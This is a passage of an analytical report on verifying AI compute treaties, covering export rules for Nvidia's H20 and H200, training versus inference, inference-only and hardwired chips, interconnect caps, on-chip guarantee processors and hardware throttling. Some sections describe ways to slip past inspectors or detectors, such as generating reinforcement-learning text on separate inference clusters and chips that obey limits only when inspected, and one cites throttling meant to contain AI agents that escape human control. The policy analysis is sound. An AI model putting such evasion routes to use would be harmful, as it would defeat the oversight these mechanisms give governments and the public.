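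An inspector who searched the building for graphics processors would find none. Yet each LineShine processor does about 48 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it a total processing performance of about 3,100 under the American formula for AI chips, before counting any faster arithmetic on shorter numbers. 翁 describes the design as merging supercomputing with AI. An inspector who identified dangerous machines by processor type would miss the highest-ranked computer in the world, while one who went by speed would at least notice it.

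The TOP500 list is also incomplete, because owners choose whether to submit their machines. *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* (James, 2026) describes LineShine as ending years of Chinese absence, but only new leading machines had been missing, and many older Chinese systems had stayed on the list.

### When the scientific computation is the hazard

Governments restricted exports of fast computers because of what scientists could calculate with them. That history is a good reason to be cautious about exempting scientific computing from an AI treaty on the assumption that it is harmless.

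A nuclear weapon simulation divides the device into small cells and repeatedly updates the pressure, temperature and motion in each one. A climate model does much the same with the atmosphere. The two programs differ in their physics and input data, both of which are stored in files. McLoughlin and Fergusson stress that reliable simulations of nuclear explosions depend on data from real tests, and that the few countries with such data guard it closely. A fast computer therefore helps a newcomer much less than it helps an established nuclear power. Engineers designed the first atomic bombs without fast computers, using slide rules. A country that already has test data can use simulation to reduce or avoid further tests, which also makes its progress harder for others to see.

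Armed forces want accurate weather forecasts, as do airlines and farmers. Goodman and colleagues found a group of military applications that needed about 10,000 MTOPS, including battlefield surveillance, defence against anti-ship missiles, and forecasts precise enough to plan operations. Similarly, investigators of the Douma attack simulated how chlorine had spread through a building, and an attacker could run a similar program to decide where to release the gas.

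The hazard also doesn't always grow with the size of the computation. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a widely told story that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer of 958 MTOPS, less than a tenth of what the better desktops of 2004 could do. If the story is right, any office could soon run a computation of great military value, and a limit on speed could no longer prevent it. Other countries lacked knowledge of aircraft design rather than computing power.

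An AI treaty could reasonably leave weapons simulation to other agreements. But its inspectors would still have to check a supercomputer whose owner said it was used for science, because scientific computing includes both harmless and dangerous work, and can include training an AI model.

### 64-bit arithmetic as a marker

The precision of a chip's arithmetic might help to separate scientific computing from AI. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant digits, while a 16-bit number holds about three. Many simulations need the extra digits because they add up tiny changes over millions of steps. Suppose a simulated patch of ocean is at 15 degrees and warms by 0.001 degrees at each step. In the standard 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 15 are about 0.008 apart, so the computer rounds each new temperature back to 15 and the ocean never warms. AI models can use much less precise numbers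 because a small error in one of billions of weights rarely changes the output.

Circuits for 64-bit multiplication take up a lot of space on a chip, and AI customers have little use for them. Nvidia's specifications show how far the company has been willing to cut them, in trillions of operations a second:

| Chip | Launched | 64-bit speed | 16-bit speed | 16-bit speed ÷ 64-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
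| H100 | 2022 | 67 | 990 | 15 |
| B200 | 2024 | about 40 | 2,250 | about 56 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 1.2 | 2,250 | about 1,900 |

The B300 is about as fast at 64-bit arithmetic as the RTX 4090D gaming card. A server with eight H100s has an adjusted peak performance of about 160, using the weight of 0.3, which is above the limit of 70. A server with eight B300s scores only about 3, although it is more than twice as fast for AI. A control based on 64-bit speed would therefore restrict the older H100 server but not the newer B300 server, though the separate rules for AI chips now cover both.

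Finding B300s is good evidence that the owner bought them for AI, but it does little to help an inspector looking for forbidden AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 large halls contain chips with strong 64-bit arithmetic for science, the other 80 contain B300s, and two of those 80 are running forbidden training. Finding B300s in a hall then raises the probability of forbidden training there from 2% to 2.5%.

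Strong 64-bit arithmetic is little reassurance that a chip is being used for simulation rather than AI, because the circuits for one use do not prevent the other. The H100 was a leading chip for training AI models and is also good at simulation, so a hall full of H100s could belong to a climate institute or an AI company.

Software weakens the marker further, because programmers can build a long multiplication from short ones, much as people do on paper. For example, a device that can multiply only two-digit numbers can still be used to multiply 1,234 by 5,678 if the numbers are split into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. The four products are 12 × 56 = 672, 12 × 78 = 936, 34 × 56 = 1,904 and 34 × 78 = 2,652. Shifting each product to its proper place and adding gives the exact answer, 6,720,000 + 93,600 + 190,400 + 2,652 = 7,006,652.

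A method named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki applies this idea to whole matrices. A 64-bit number has 53 binary digits of precision, so eight slices of seven digits are enough to hold them. Multiplying each slice of one number by each slice of the other would take 64 short products, but the software can skip the smallest and compute only 36. The B200 does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Dividing by 36 gives the equivalent of 125 trillion 64-bit operations a second, about three times what its 64-bit circuits can do. The real gain is smaller, because the chip also has to slice the numbers and add up the results.

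Nvidia added a method of this kind to its standard mathematics software in 2025. It advertises about 33 trillion 64-bit operations a second from the hardware of Rubin, its 2026 generation, and about 200 trillion for matrix multiplication with emulation. Researchers at AMD doubt that emulation works as well in real simulations as in benchmarks. AMD has a commercial interest in that view, because it sells competing chips with more 64-bit circuits, but emulation does have difficulty with matrices that contain both very large and very small numbers. The slices may miss the digits of the small numbers unless the software uses more slices, which takes longer.

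Emulation also speeds up only matrix multiplication, and many simulations spend most of their time on other work. On the TOP500's main test, which is mostly dense matrix arithmetic, LineShine, for example, reached 2,198 million billion operations a second. It reached only 22 million billion, or 1% as many, on a second test in which most of the matrix entries are zero, as in many physical simulations. The processors spent most of that test waiting for data from memory.

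Calculations of this kind may not require a chip with much 64-bit speed. Each non-zero entry takes about 12 bytes to store, including its position, and requires one multiplication and one addition. The B300 can read about 8 trillion bytes a second from memory, enough data for 1.3 trillion operations a second, and its 64-bit circuits can perform about 1.2 trillion. On paper, even though the B300 has hardly any 64-bit hardware, it could process the data for such a simulation almost as fast as its memory can supply it.

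Some scientists have also found that they can calculate with fewer digits. Europe's main weather centre moved its operational forecasts to 32-bit arithmetic in 2021, after tests showed that the forecasts were about as accurate and took much less time. This may be harder in other fields, such as chemistry.

### Whether the hardware is drifting apart

Hardware for science and hardware for AI appear to be diverging. Only 27 machines were new to the November 2026 TOP500 list, the fewest since it began in 1993, while sales of AI chips were at record levels. The list's organisers say that growth has moved to large AI clusters. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power now exceeds that of 15 million H100s, and JUPITER would make up about 0.16% of such a total. Science accounts for so few sales that a chip company has little reason to give up space on its best-selling products for 64-bit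 circuits. AMD has responded by planning separate versions of its next accelerator, including one with strong 64-bit hardware for supercomputing centres.

Other evidence suggests that the two are merging. The highest-ranked new machine on the list, a South Korean one, uses the same superchips as JUPITER. Nvidia nearly removed 64-bit arithmetic from the B300 but restored much of it in Rubin. In November 2025 the US government launched the Genesis Mission, which uses the supercomputers of national laboratories and private companies for AI and science together.

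Scientists will most likely keep using chips designed mainly for AI, with software or a modest amount of extra circuitry to supply the missing digits, though a few centres will probably pay for something more specialised. If so, the 64-bit marker will become less informative, because it will be increasingly normal to do science in halls of AI chips.

A marker could work better in the opposite direction if somebody made a chip that was good at 64-bit arithmetic but no faster with shorter numbers. Suppose a machine had 24,000 such chips, each doing 60 trillion operations a second at any bit length. At 30% of that speed, it would need more than seven years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, compared with JUPITER's five months. An inspector could then be fairly confident that a science centre of this size was not secretly training a frontier model. But scientists have little reason to ask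 for such a chip, because many now want to train AI models on their simulation results.

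## Nvidia's H20 and H200 and the line between training and inference

Many proposals for limiting AI would restrict training, which changes a model's weights, but mostly not inference, which runs a finished model. If some chips were good for inference but useless for training, governments could let anyone buy them, and inspectors would only have to check the rest. Nvidia took a step towards such a chip when it designed the H20 for China, though its aim was only to meet an American export limit.

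### How the two tasks strain a chip

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the chip cannot start on the next until it has finished the last. For every token, it must fetch the weights from memory again, and it uses each weight for only one multiplication and one addition. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this at roughly one to two operations per byte of data. The multipliers are idle most of the time, so the chip's speed depends on its memory bandwidth, the amount of data it can read from memory each second.

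In most training the text already exists, so the chip can work on thousands of tokens at once and use each weight thousands of times before fetching the next. Its speed then depends mainly on how fast it does arithmetic, though large training runs also need fast links between chips. A user's question is also available in full from the start, so inference begins with a short stage that needs fast arithmetic and continues with a longer one that needs memory bandwidth.

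A chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it must do per byte read from memory to keep its multipliers busy. The H20 and H100 figures below come from Liu (2026), *Think Before You Grid-Search*, and the H200 figures come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. TPP is the 8-bit figure multiplied by 8.

| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Bandwidth (trillion bytes a second) | 8-bit operations a second (trillions) | TPP | Operations per byte |
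|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 96 | 4.0 | 296 | 2,368 | 74 |
| H100 | 80 | 3.35 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 591 |
| H200 | 141 | 4.8 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 412 |

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but 19% more memory bandwidth. Suppose a model with 70 billion one-byte weights gives a 500-token answer to a 2,000-token question. Processing the question takes 280 trillion operations, which an H100 at full speed completes in 0.14 seconds and an H20 in 0.95. The chip then reads 70 gigabytes of weights for each token of the answer, which takes the H100 about 21 milliseconds and the H20 17.5. In total, the H100 takes 10.6 seconds and the H20 takes 9.7.

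This example favors the H20, because companies usually serve many users at once, which lets a chip use each weight several times per fetch. If a chip had to read only the weights, the H100 would overtake the H20 at about 44 simultaneous users. But the chip also has to read a stored record of each user's conversation, and in many models different users need different parts of the weights. Liu calculates that a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, serving 64 users at once on H20s, does only about 11 operations per byte. That is still far below 74 operations per byte, so the H20's slower arithmetic would hardly slow the model down.

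### A chip designed around an arithmetic limit

The export rule of October 2023 limited neither memory bandwidth nor the speed of links between chips, so Nvidia kept both fast in the H20. For a chip of that size, the rule's lower tier began at a TPP of 2,400, and the H20 scores 2,368, or 1.3% less. Before the launch, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that one of Nvidia's new chips for China, almost certainly the H20, would be over 20% faster than the H100 at running language models.

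The H20 does about 148 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic used for training, slightly fewer than an RTX 4090 gaming card. It is much better suited to training than that comparison suggests, because it has four times the memory and the high-speed links between chips that the gaming card lacks. On the assumptions used earlier for gaming cards, a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would need about 260,000 H20s, compared with 39,000 H100s, so training on H20s is expensive but still possible.

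At least one buyer may have used H20s in this way. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quotes a group that said Tencent, the Chinese internet company, had installed H20s in a facility used to train a large model, probably in breach of a separate American rule on supercomputers. Even if the group was right about the facility, the H20s might have been generating text for training while other chips updated the weights.

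### From the H20 licence to the January 2026 rule

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China, which Nvidia expected to cost it up to $5.5 billion. *China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, reports that officials privately told chip companies that month that the controls now also covered chips with memory bandwidth above 1.1 trillion bytes a second, whatever their TPP. By December officials had not added this limit to the published regulations.

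The US government changed course in July 2025 and said it would grant licences for the H20. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, another think tank, says that the government approved only limited quantities and that Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip. In the autumn President Trump refused to let Nvidia sell China the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell chip. On 8 December he announced that he would allow sales of the H200, which has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A but does fewer calculations per second.

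The H200, which the United States was now offering China, is good at both training and inference. It has the same processor as the H100, with more and faster memory. In IFP's comparison, it offers about 70% as much training arithmetic per dollar as Nvidia's B300, then the company's best chip, and about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. IFP estimated that Chinese companies could use it to build training clusters as powerful as American ones for about 50% more money.

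The formal rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), followed in January 2026. It replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips that have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of 15,832 and bandwidth of 4,800, about three quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X, which the rule names, has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have set the TPP limit just above it. Nvidia's B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and bandwidth of 8,000.

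The bureau included bandwidth, closing the gap that had let the H20 through in 2023, but set the limit so high that the H20 falls well below it. A chip must also already be on sale in the United States, which prevents Nvidia from designing a new one to fit the limit. The exporter must then meet a series of conditions.

| What the exporter must certify or supply | What someone would examine to check it |
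|---|---|
| An independent American laboratory has confirmed the specifications of every shipment, if need be from a sample | the chips |
| Exports to China and Macau come to no more than half of what American customers have received of the same product | sales records |
| The exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity that would serve them | order books and production plans |
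| The chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons uses or users, who may not have remote access either | the customer and its work |
| The customer screens the people who use the chips remotely, and the exporter lists intended remote users from seven countries, including China and Russia | the customer's records |
| A customer that rents out the chips will not pass on weights trained on them to undisclosed users without permission | where copies of files go |
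| The customer's premises are physically secure | the building |

Only the laboratory test concerns the chip itself. An H200 used to recommend clothes and one used to help design a missile would get the same test results, so the bureau had to ask about the customer. It also had to limit volume, because buyers can connect many permitted chips. If American customers had received two million H200s, the rule would allow one million to go to China. Together, those chips would provide an enormous amount of computing power, however modest each one is.

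The answers about customers are harder to check than the specifications because the exporter gets much of the information from the customer, who has an interest in the outcome. The bureau says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but it does not promise inspections. None of the conditions requires the customer to use the chips only for inference. The condition on weights mentions training, but it restricts who may receive the result, not whether the customer may train a model.

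### Sales and shipments by late 2026

The Commerce Department approved licences for about 879,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD between December 2025 and May 2026, according to a congressional committee cited in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. If all 879,000 had been H200s, they would have been enough for about 22 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

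Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that all four companies are on a Pentagon list of firms that it alleges the Chinese military backs. The Commerce Department uses a different test for military users, so the approvals did not necessarily break its own rule. Still, the disagreement shows that a buyer's identity is weak evidence of how it will use a chip. Tencent runs games and a messaging service for hundreds of millions of people, so even if an official knew that it had links to the army, they would not know what any particular chip was doing.

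In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the approved chips had arrived in mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

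China had become the main obstacle. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) says that Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. With that many, one company would need about 13 months for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. CFR had said that China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips. That explanation looks weaker now that China has restricted imports of the better chips too.

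On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She did not explain why. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth in the quarter that ended on 25 October, which is hard to reconcile with the estimated stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of those chips must have arrived since then, and $2.4 billion would come to only $4,000 for each. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sales to China, or perhaps the estimate of the stock is too high.

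Two days after Kress spoke, the United States extended its controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The bureau had held since 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, the total for about 758 H200s, to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the requirement also applies if the data centre later changes its use of the chips.

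The new threshold again counts only arithmetic performance. A data centre would need about 5,070 chips like the H20 to reach 12 million TPP, and together they would have more than five times the memory bandwidth of the 758 H200s. A company renting chips to run models rather than train them could therefore do much more within the same allowance by choosing chips like the H20.

### Training that consists largely of inference

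The contrast between training and inference applies best to the first stage of building a language model, when the model learns to predict text that people have already written. Developers now follow this stage with a lot of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, such as solving a math problem or writing a piece of software, and a program or another model scores them. The computer then adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely, copies the new weights to the chips that generate text, and starts another round.

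The model writes the attempts one token at a time, just as it writes answers to users, so generating them is inference. *RollArt* (2025), a paper on organising this kind of training, describes systems that generate the attempts on H20s and adjust the weights on H800s, which are fast at arithmetic. *StreamRL* (2025) tested such a division on a model of 7 billion weights, using 32 H20s in a separate cloud cluster for generation and keeping the H800s for adjusting the weights. For the same hardware cost, this setup did 1.23 to 1.31 times as much work as a single data centre doing everything. Even for a model of 72 billion weights, sending new weights between the sites over a fast dedicated line took less than ten seconds per round, or under 2% of the round.

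An inspector who visited only the H20 cluster would find chips running a model and producing text. These chips would not be updating any weights, but the training could not continue without them. A treaty that defined training by the type of calculation would therefore not cover this cluster. If the treaty defined training by its purpose instead, the inspector would have to find out where the text went.

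Generation's share of reinforcement learning depends on whether one counts arithmetic or time. Generating a token takes about two operations per weight and learning from it takes about six, so generation is a quarter of the arithmetic if the developer uses every token once. Its share of the chips' time is larger, because chips are often idle during generation while data arrives from memory. If chips reach 10% of their peak speed while generating and 40% while learning, which are plausible but invented figures, generation takes 57% of the time. Developers also discard attempts that teach the model nothing, for instance when it solves a problem every time, which raises generation's share further.

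Reinforcement learning can also take little computing compared with the earlier training. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s to train its V3 model. Turning V3 into R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous in January 2025, took about 147,000 more, mostly for reinforcement learning. A cluster of 512 chips could do that work in about 12 days. An inspector looking for halls of 10,000 chips would have had no reason to notice such a cluster, although R1 was far better than V3 at mathematics and programming.

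### What more inference can add

A developer can also get better results from a model without changing its weights, by letting it reason for longer or make more attempts. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, 50 independent attempts have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of producing at least one correct solution. A program that can recognise correct solutions can then select one. The gain is smaller if answers are hard to check or the model keeps making the same mistake.

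OpenAI's o3 model provided an early example in December 2024. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 76% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 88% with 1,024, using about 172 times as much computation. That is a lot of computation for 12 percentage points, though the gain may be larger or smaller on other tasks. But if a rule required testing a model's abilities only once, at the end of training, the result would depend on how much computation the testers used.

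AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, also run on inference. IFP argues that a country with more inference computing can run more capable agents and models that reason more deeply, and that if AI increasingly speeds up AI research, a lead in total inference computing could be the key to a lead in AI. IFP had reason to stress this because it was arguing against selling H200s, but its reasoning is sound, though incomplete. If agents found a more efficient way to train models, a later training run would need fewer chips, and anyone watching for it would be less likely to notice it.

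Even chips that are bad at training can run many agents. Liu calculates that 16 H20s have enough memory to handle about 644 requests at once for the DeepSeek model, if each involves about 8,000 tokens of text. A hall of 10,000 H20s would contain 625 such groups, enough for about 400,000 requests. An agent needs to keep track of more text, perhaps 80,000 tokens, which would reduce the total to about 40,000. This is the limit set by memory, and a real system would manage fewer. The same hall would need about seven years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Inspectors who cared only about training could reasonably ignore it, but whether 40,000 agents are harmless depends on the model and their instructions.

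### Whether training is a good stand-in for danger

Treaty drafters have good reasons to concentrate on training. Somebody has to train a dangerous model before anyone can use it, so preventing one training run prevents every later use of that model. Inspectors can also look for a large run, because it draws a lot of power for months and, as CFR notes, is easiest to do with all the chips in one place. Inference is much easier to disperse. Each of the 625 groups of H20s could work in a different building without slowing the others down, and once the weights exist, a thief needs only a copy of them and enough chips to run the model.

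However, "training" covers a great deal of harmless work, including the model of brain structure on the JUPITER supercomputer. In the earlier invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 data centres are carrying out forbidden training. If half of all data centres train models, learning that a particular one does so raises the probability of forbidden training there from 1% to 2%. Suppose an inspector learns instead that 10,000 of its chips have worked on a single run for weeks. If only 2,000 data centres do that, including all 1,000 forbidden ones, the probability is 50%. Most of the evidence comes from the size of the run, but inspectors still need a way to tell training from inference.

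The size of a training run is also becoming a less reliable sign of danger. Better methods let developers build equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed limit catches fewer of the runs it is meant to catch each year. Developers can also add abilities with runs as short as R1's, or with no training at all. A limit on large training runs is still a reasonable way to stop people from building new frontier models from scratch, particularly if it counts text generated for reinforcement learning as part of the run. It offers much less protection against existing models, whose danger depends on who runs them, for what purpose and on how many chips.

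## Chips designed to refuse certain work

The H20 is slow at training because Nvidia cut its arithmetic speed to meet an export limit. If engineers could build a chip that did only permitted work, an inspector who found one would have good evidence that its owner was obeying the rules. An owner who still used unrestricted chips might have to explain why.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

In 2021 Nvidia tried to make a graphics card worse at one legal use. At the time, people could earn money by mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant guessing the answer to a numerical puzzle millions of times a second. Graphics cards were good at this because they can make many guesses at once. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* names mining as one of the main reasons people were buying new cards.

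*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced Nvidia's response. The new RTX 3060's driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, would look for specific attributes of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut the mining speed by about half. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* gives the speeds as 40 to 45 million guesses a second without the limiter and 20 to 25 million with it. Nvidia's announcement does not list the attributes, but mining was fairly easy to recognize because every Ethereum miner had to perform the same published calculation.

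Nvidia wanted, for commercial reasons, to keep gaming cards for gamers and sell miners a separate product, the CMP, which had no display outputs and could not do graphics. An inspector who found a hall of CMP cards could be fairly sure the owner had bought them for mining. A working limiter would also have made a hall of RTX 3060s weaker evidence of mining, since a miner would have earned only half as much from each card.

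Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. The limiter failed in mid-March 2021, about three weeks after the card went on sale, though Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reports that Nvidia later reinstated it. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

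AI training is harder to single out than Ethereum mining was, because developers can train a model in many ways. Training also uses no special operation that a designer could leave out. Suppose a model multiplies an input of 3 by a weight of 2 and outputs 6, but the right answer was 5. To find out how to change the weight, the computer multiplies the error, 1, by the input, 3. That is the same kind of multiplication as 2 × 3, and nothing in the numbers marks the 1 as an error.

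### Processors built for inference

Some companies now design chips only for running language models. On 24 June 2026, OpenAI (2026) and the chip company Broadcom announced Jalapeño, which OpenAI plans to install in gigawatt-scale data centres. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) contrasts it with Nvidia's Rubin chips, which can both train and run models. Jalapeño is meant for current and future language models from across the industry, so finding one would not show which model it was running.

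A determined owner could probably program a chip built for inference to do some training, perhaps very slowly, because training consists mostly of the same multiplications. The owner could also use the chip to generate text for reinforcement learning, as developers have done with the H20.

How much an inspector learns from these chips also depends on how many law-abiding companies switch to them. Assume that, of the 1,000 data centres carrying out forbidden training in the earlier invented example of 100,000, 2% contain only inference chips. If half of the permitted data centres also contain only inference chips, finding only those chips at a site lowers the probability of forbidden training there from 1% to about 0.04%, while finding general-purpose chips raises it only to about 2%. If 95% of the permitted data centres had switched, finding general-purpose chips would raise it to about 17%.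 That many are unlikely to switch completely while companies are still allowed to train models and want to use the same chips for training and inference.

### A model fixed in silicon

Taalas, a Canadian company, makes much more specialised chips. Its HC1 has the weights of one language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, built into its transistors. Notebookcheck compares it to the chips that have largely replaced graphics cards in cryptocurrency mining and are useless for anything else.

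Taalas's HC1 chip generates about 17,000 tokens a second for a single user. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports the company's claim that this is 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200, at a tenth of the power. According to Taalas, the chip has an area of 815 mm², about the same as an H100, but it holds only 8 billion weights. Taalas's founder, Bajic, acknowledges in *The path to ubiquitous AI* that storing most of these weights in as few as three bits makes the model's answers somewhat worse. The second-generation HC2 is meant for models of about 20 billion weights. If each chip holds that many, a model with a trillion weights would need 50 chips, each with different weights.

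The HC1 cannot render a video game, simulate the climate or run another company's model. Its owner cannot retrain the built-in model either, because the weights are part of the chip. But the owner can add a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that corrects the fixed ones. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter might consist of two matrices of 4,096 by 16, which together hold about 131,000 adjustable weights, less than 1% of the 16.8 million fixed ones. An adapter can give the model a new speciality, and possibly change which requests it refuses. A developer could also train a different model elsewhere on the chip's output, which would be about 1.5 billion tokens a day at full speed.

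Of all AI chips, one with a particular model's weights built into its transistors comes closest to plutonium as evidence. If a treaty banned that model, the chip would have hardly any innocent use, so finding one would be strong evidence of a violation. An inspector would still have to identify the model. Only two of the chip's more than 100 layers differ from one model to the next, so chips for a banned and a permitted model might look the same from outside. The inspector could turn off any adapter, give the chip some test questions and compare its answers with those of a reference copy.

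Buyers give up a lot of flexibility for the speed. Taalas says it needs about two months to turn a new model into a chip, and the customer then has to replace the old hardware. That may suit a company that runs one model for years, but not one that replaces its models every few months. In August 2026 the chip company AMD (2026) agreed to buy Taalas and said it would combine the technology with its general-purpose Instinct GPUs. LeMagIT's *Puces IA : AMD consolide son offre avec les puces de Taalas* (2026) reported in November that it was still unclear how AMD would do this. If the two kinds of chip end up in the same racks, finding the specialised ones will be much less reassuring, because general-purpose GPUs will be there too.

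### Limits on the links between chips

Designers could also let each chip do any kind of work but limit how many chips can work together. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the fast links between chips as a good place for checks, because training the most advanced models requires such links. Keep the Future Human, a website that argues for limits on AI, describes giving each chip a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would cap the size of a cluster.

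A cap on how many chips can connect to each other would affect training much more than inference. Suppose H100s could connect only in groups of 64. One group would have 5,120 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model with a trillion weights. But at 30% of its peak speed, the group would need about 167 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations.

The rule would also have to limit traffic between groups, or the owner could make them train together. In the simplest method, groups that each trained a copy of a trillion-weight model would have to exchange about 2,000 gigabytes of adjustments after every step. That would take almost four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second. The same connection could carry a great many chatbot answers, because they are text. Engineers could reduce the training traffic, as they could with scattered gaming cards, so the cap would need a generous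 safety margin.

A mild limit on the links between chips is not enough to prevent the training of a large model. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) describes as basically the same chip as the unrestricted version, apart from slower links and weaker 64-bit arithmetic.

An inspector would have to measure the speed of the links, check the cables and network equipment, and find out who could change each chip's list. The main legitimate uses lost would be permitted training and large simulations, such as the climate simulation on JUPITER.

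### Rules enforced inside the chip

A more ambitious proposal would let governments change the rules after the chips are sold. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes adding a second processor, called a guarantee processor, in a secure enclosure. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this processor would monitor every instruction and all data going to and from the AI chip. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* suggests that several countries could jointly set and update its rules, such as limits on the number of operations in a training run or the size of its dataset.

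To enforce such a maximum, the guarantee processors would have to combine their counts and track which operations belonged to the same model. Counting each chip's operations separately would not be enough. If 10,000 H100s share a run of 10²⁵ operations, each performs 10²¹, which takes about 39 days at 30% of its peak speed, and a chip that does only permitted work can easily perform that many.

Another design would put thousands of small security blocks on the chip. Each would have an allowance that shrank as the chip worked, and the chip would need a new licence when the allowance ran out. Each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. This design would limit how much the owner could compute but not what the computing was for, so whoever issued the licences would still have to ask about the work.

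Nobody has built a working prototype of these on-chip meters, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of the chips to come into use. AI may shorten the development stage. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months from design to production with help from its models, although Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, say design work began in mid-2024. Even with faster design, the millions of chips already in data centres would still lack a guarantee processor.

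An inspector would have to check that nobody had opened the enclosure, that the guarantee processor was running the agreed software, and that the site had no older chips. The burden on legitimate users is hard to estimate because nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its data had to pass through another processor. A limit on operations could also stop a large simulation unless the rules exempted it.

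### Slowing a chip during training

Chips could also slow down when a detector recognised training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, suggest classifying all work on chips covered by a treaty and automatically applying hardware limits to forbidden work.

Ma, Forzani and their colleagues at Princeton designed limits of this kind in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026). They were mainly worried about AI agents that escape human control, so they put the limits where no software could reach them. They simulated an Nvidia A100 running language models and restricted parts of its memory system, including the cache, a small, fast memory that holds data the chip will soon need again.

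| Restriction | Loss of speed when processing the question | Loss of speed when writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cache reduced to an eighth | 80% | almost none |
| Cache delay eight times as long | almost none | 80% |
| Main memory delay eight times as long | almost none | about 30% |

The restrictions took effect within 80,000 clock cycles, which is less than a ten-thousandth of a second on such a chip. Ma and Forzani tested inference, not training, and left detection to others. Training puts similar demands on a chip to processing a question, so a smaller cache would presumably slow training too. A smaller cache would also delay answers to users' questions and perhaps slow some scientific programs.

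A chip slowed by 80% takes five times as long to finish a job. A forbidden run planned for 100 days would take 500, or the developer could use five times as many chips to finish on time. Forbidden training would be much more expensive but still possible. Permitted work would be slowed just as much whenever the detector misclassified it as training, so the scheme depends heavily on the detector's accuracy.

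According to Rahman and Tajdari, inspectors would need activity counters that the owner cannot alter, signed readings that nobody can replace with readings from innocent work, and a start-up process that runs only the approved monitoring software. Inspectors could also run a training program on a sample of chips to see whether the chips slowed down. Even then, a manufacturer could cheat by making chips that obeyed the limit only during inspections. Volkswagen did something similar with diesel cars, whose software recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

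### Consumer chips that cannot train AI

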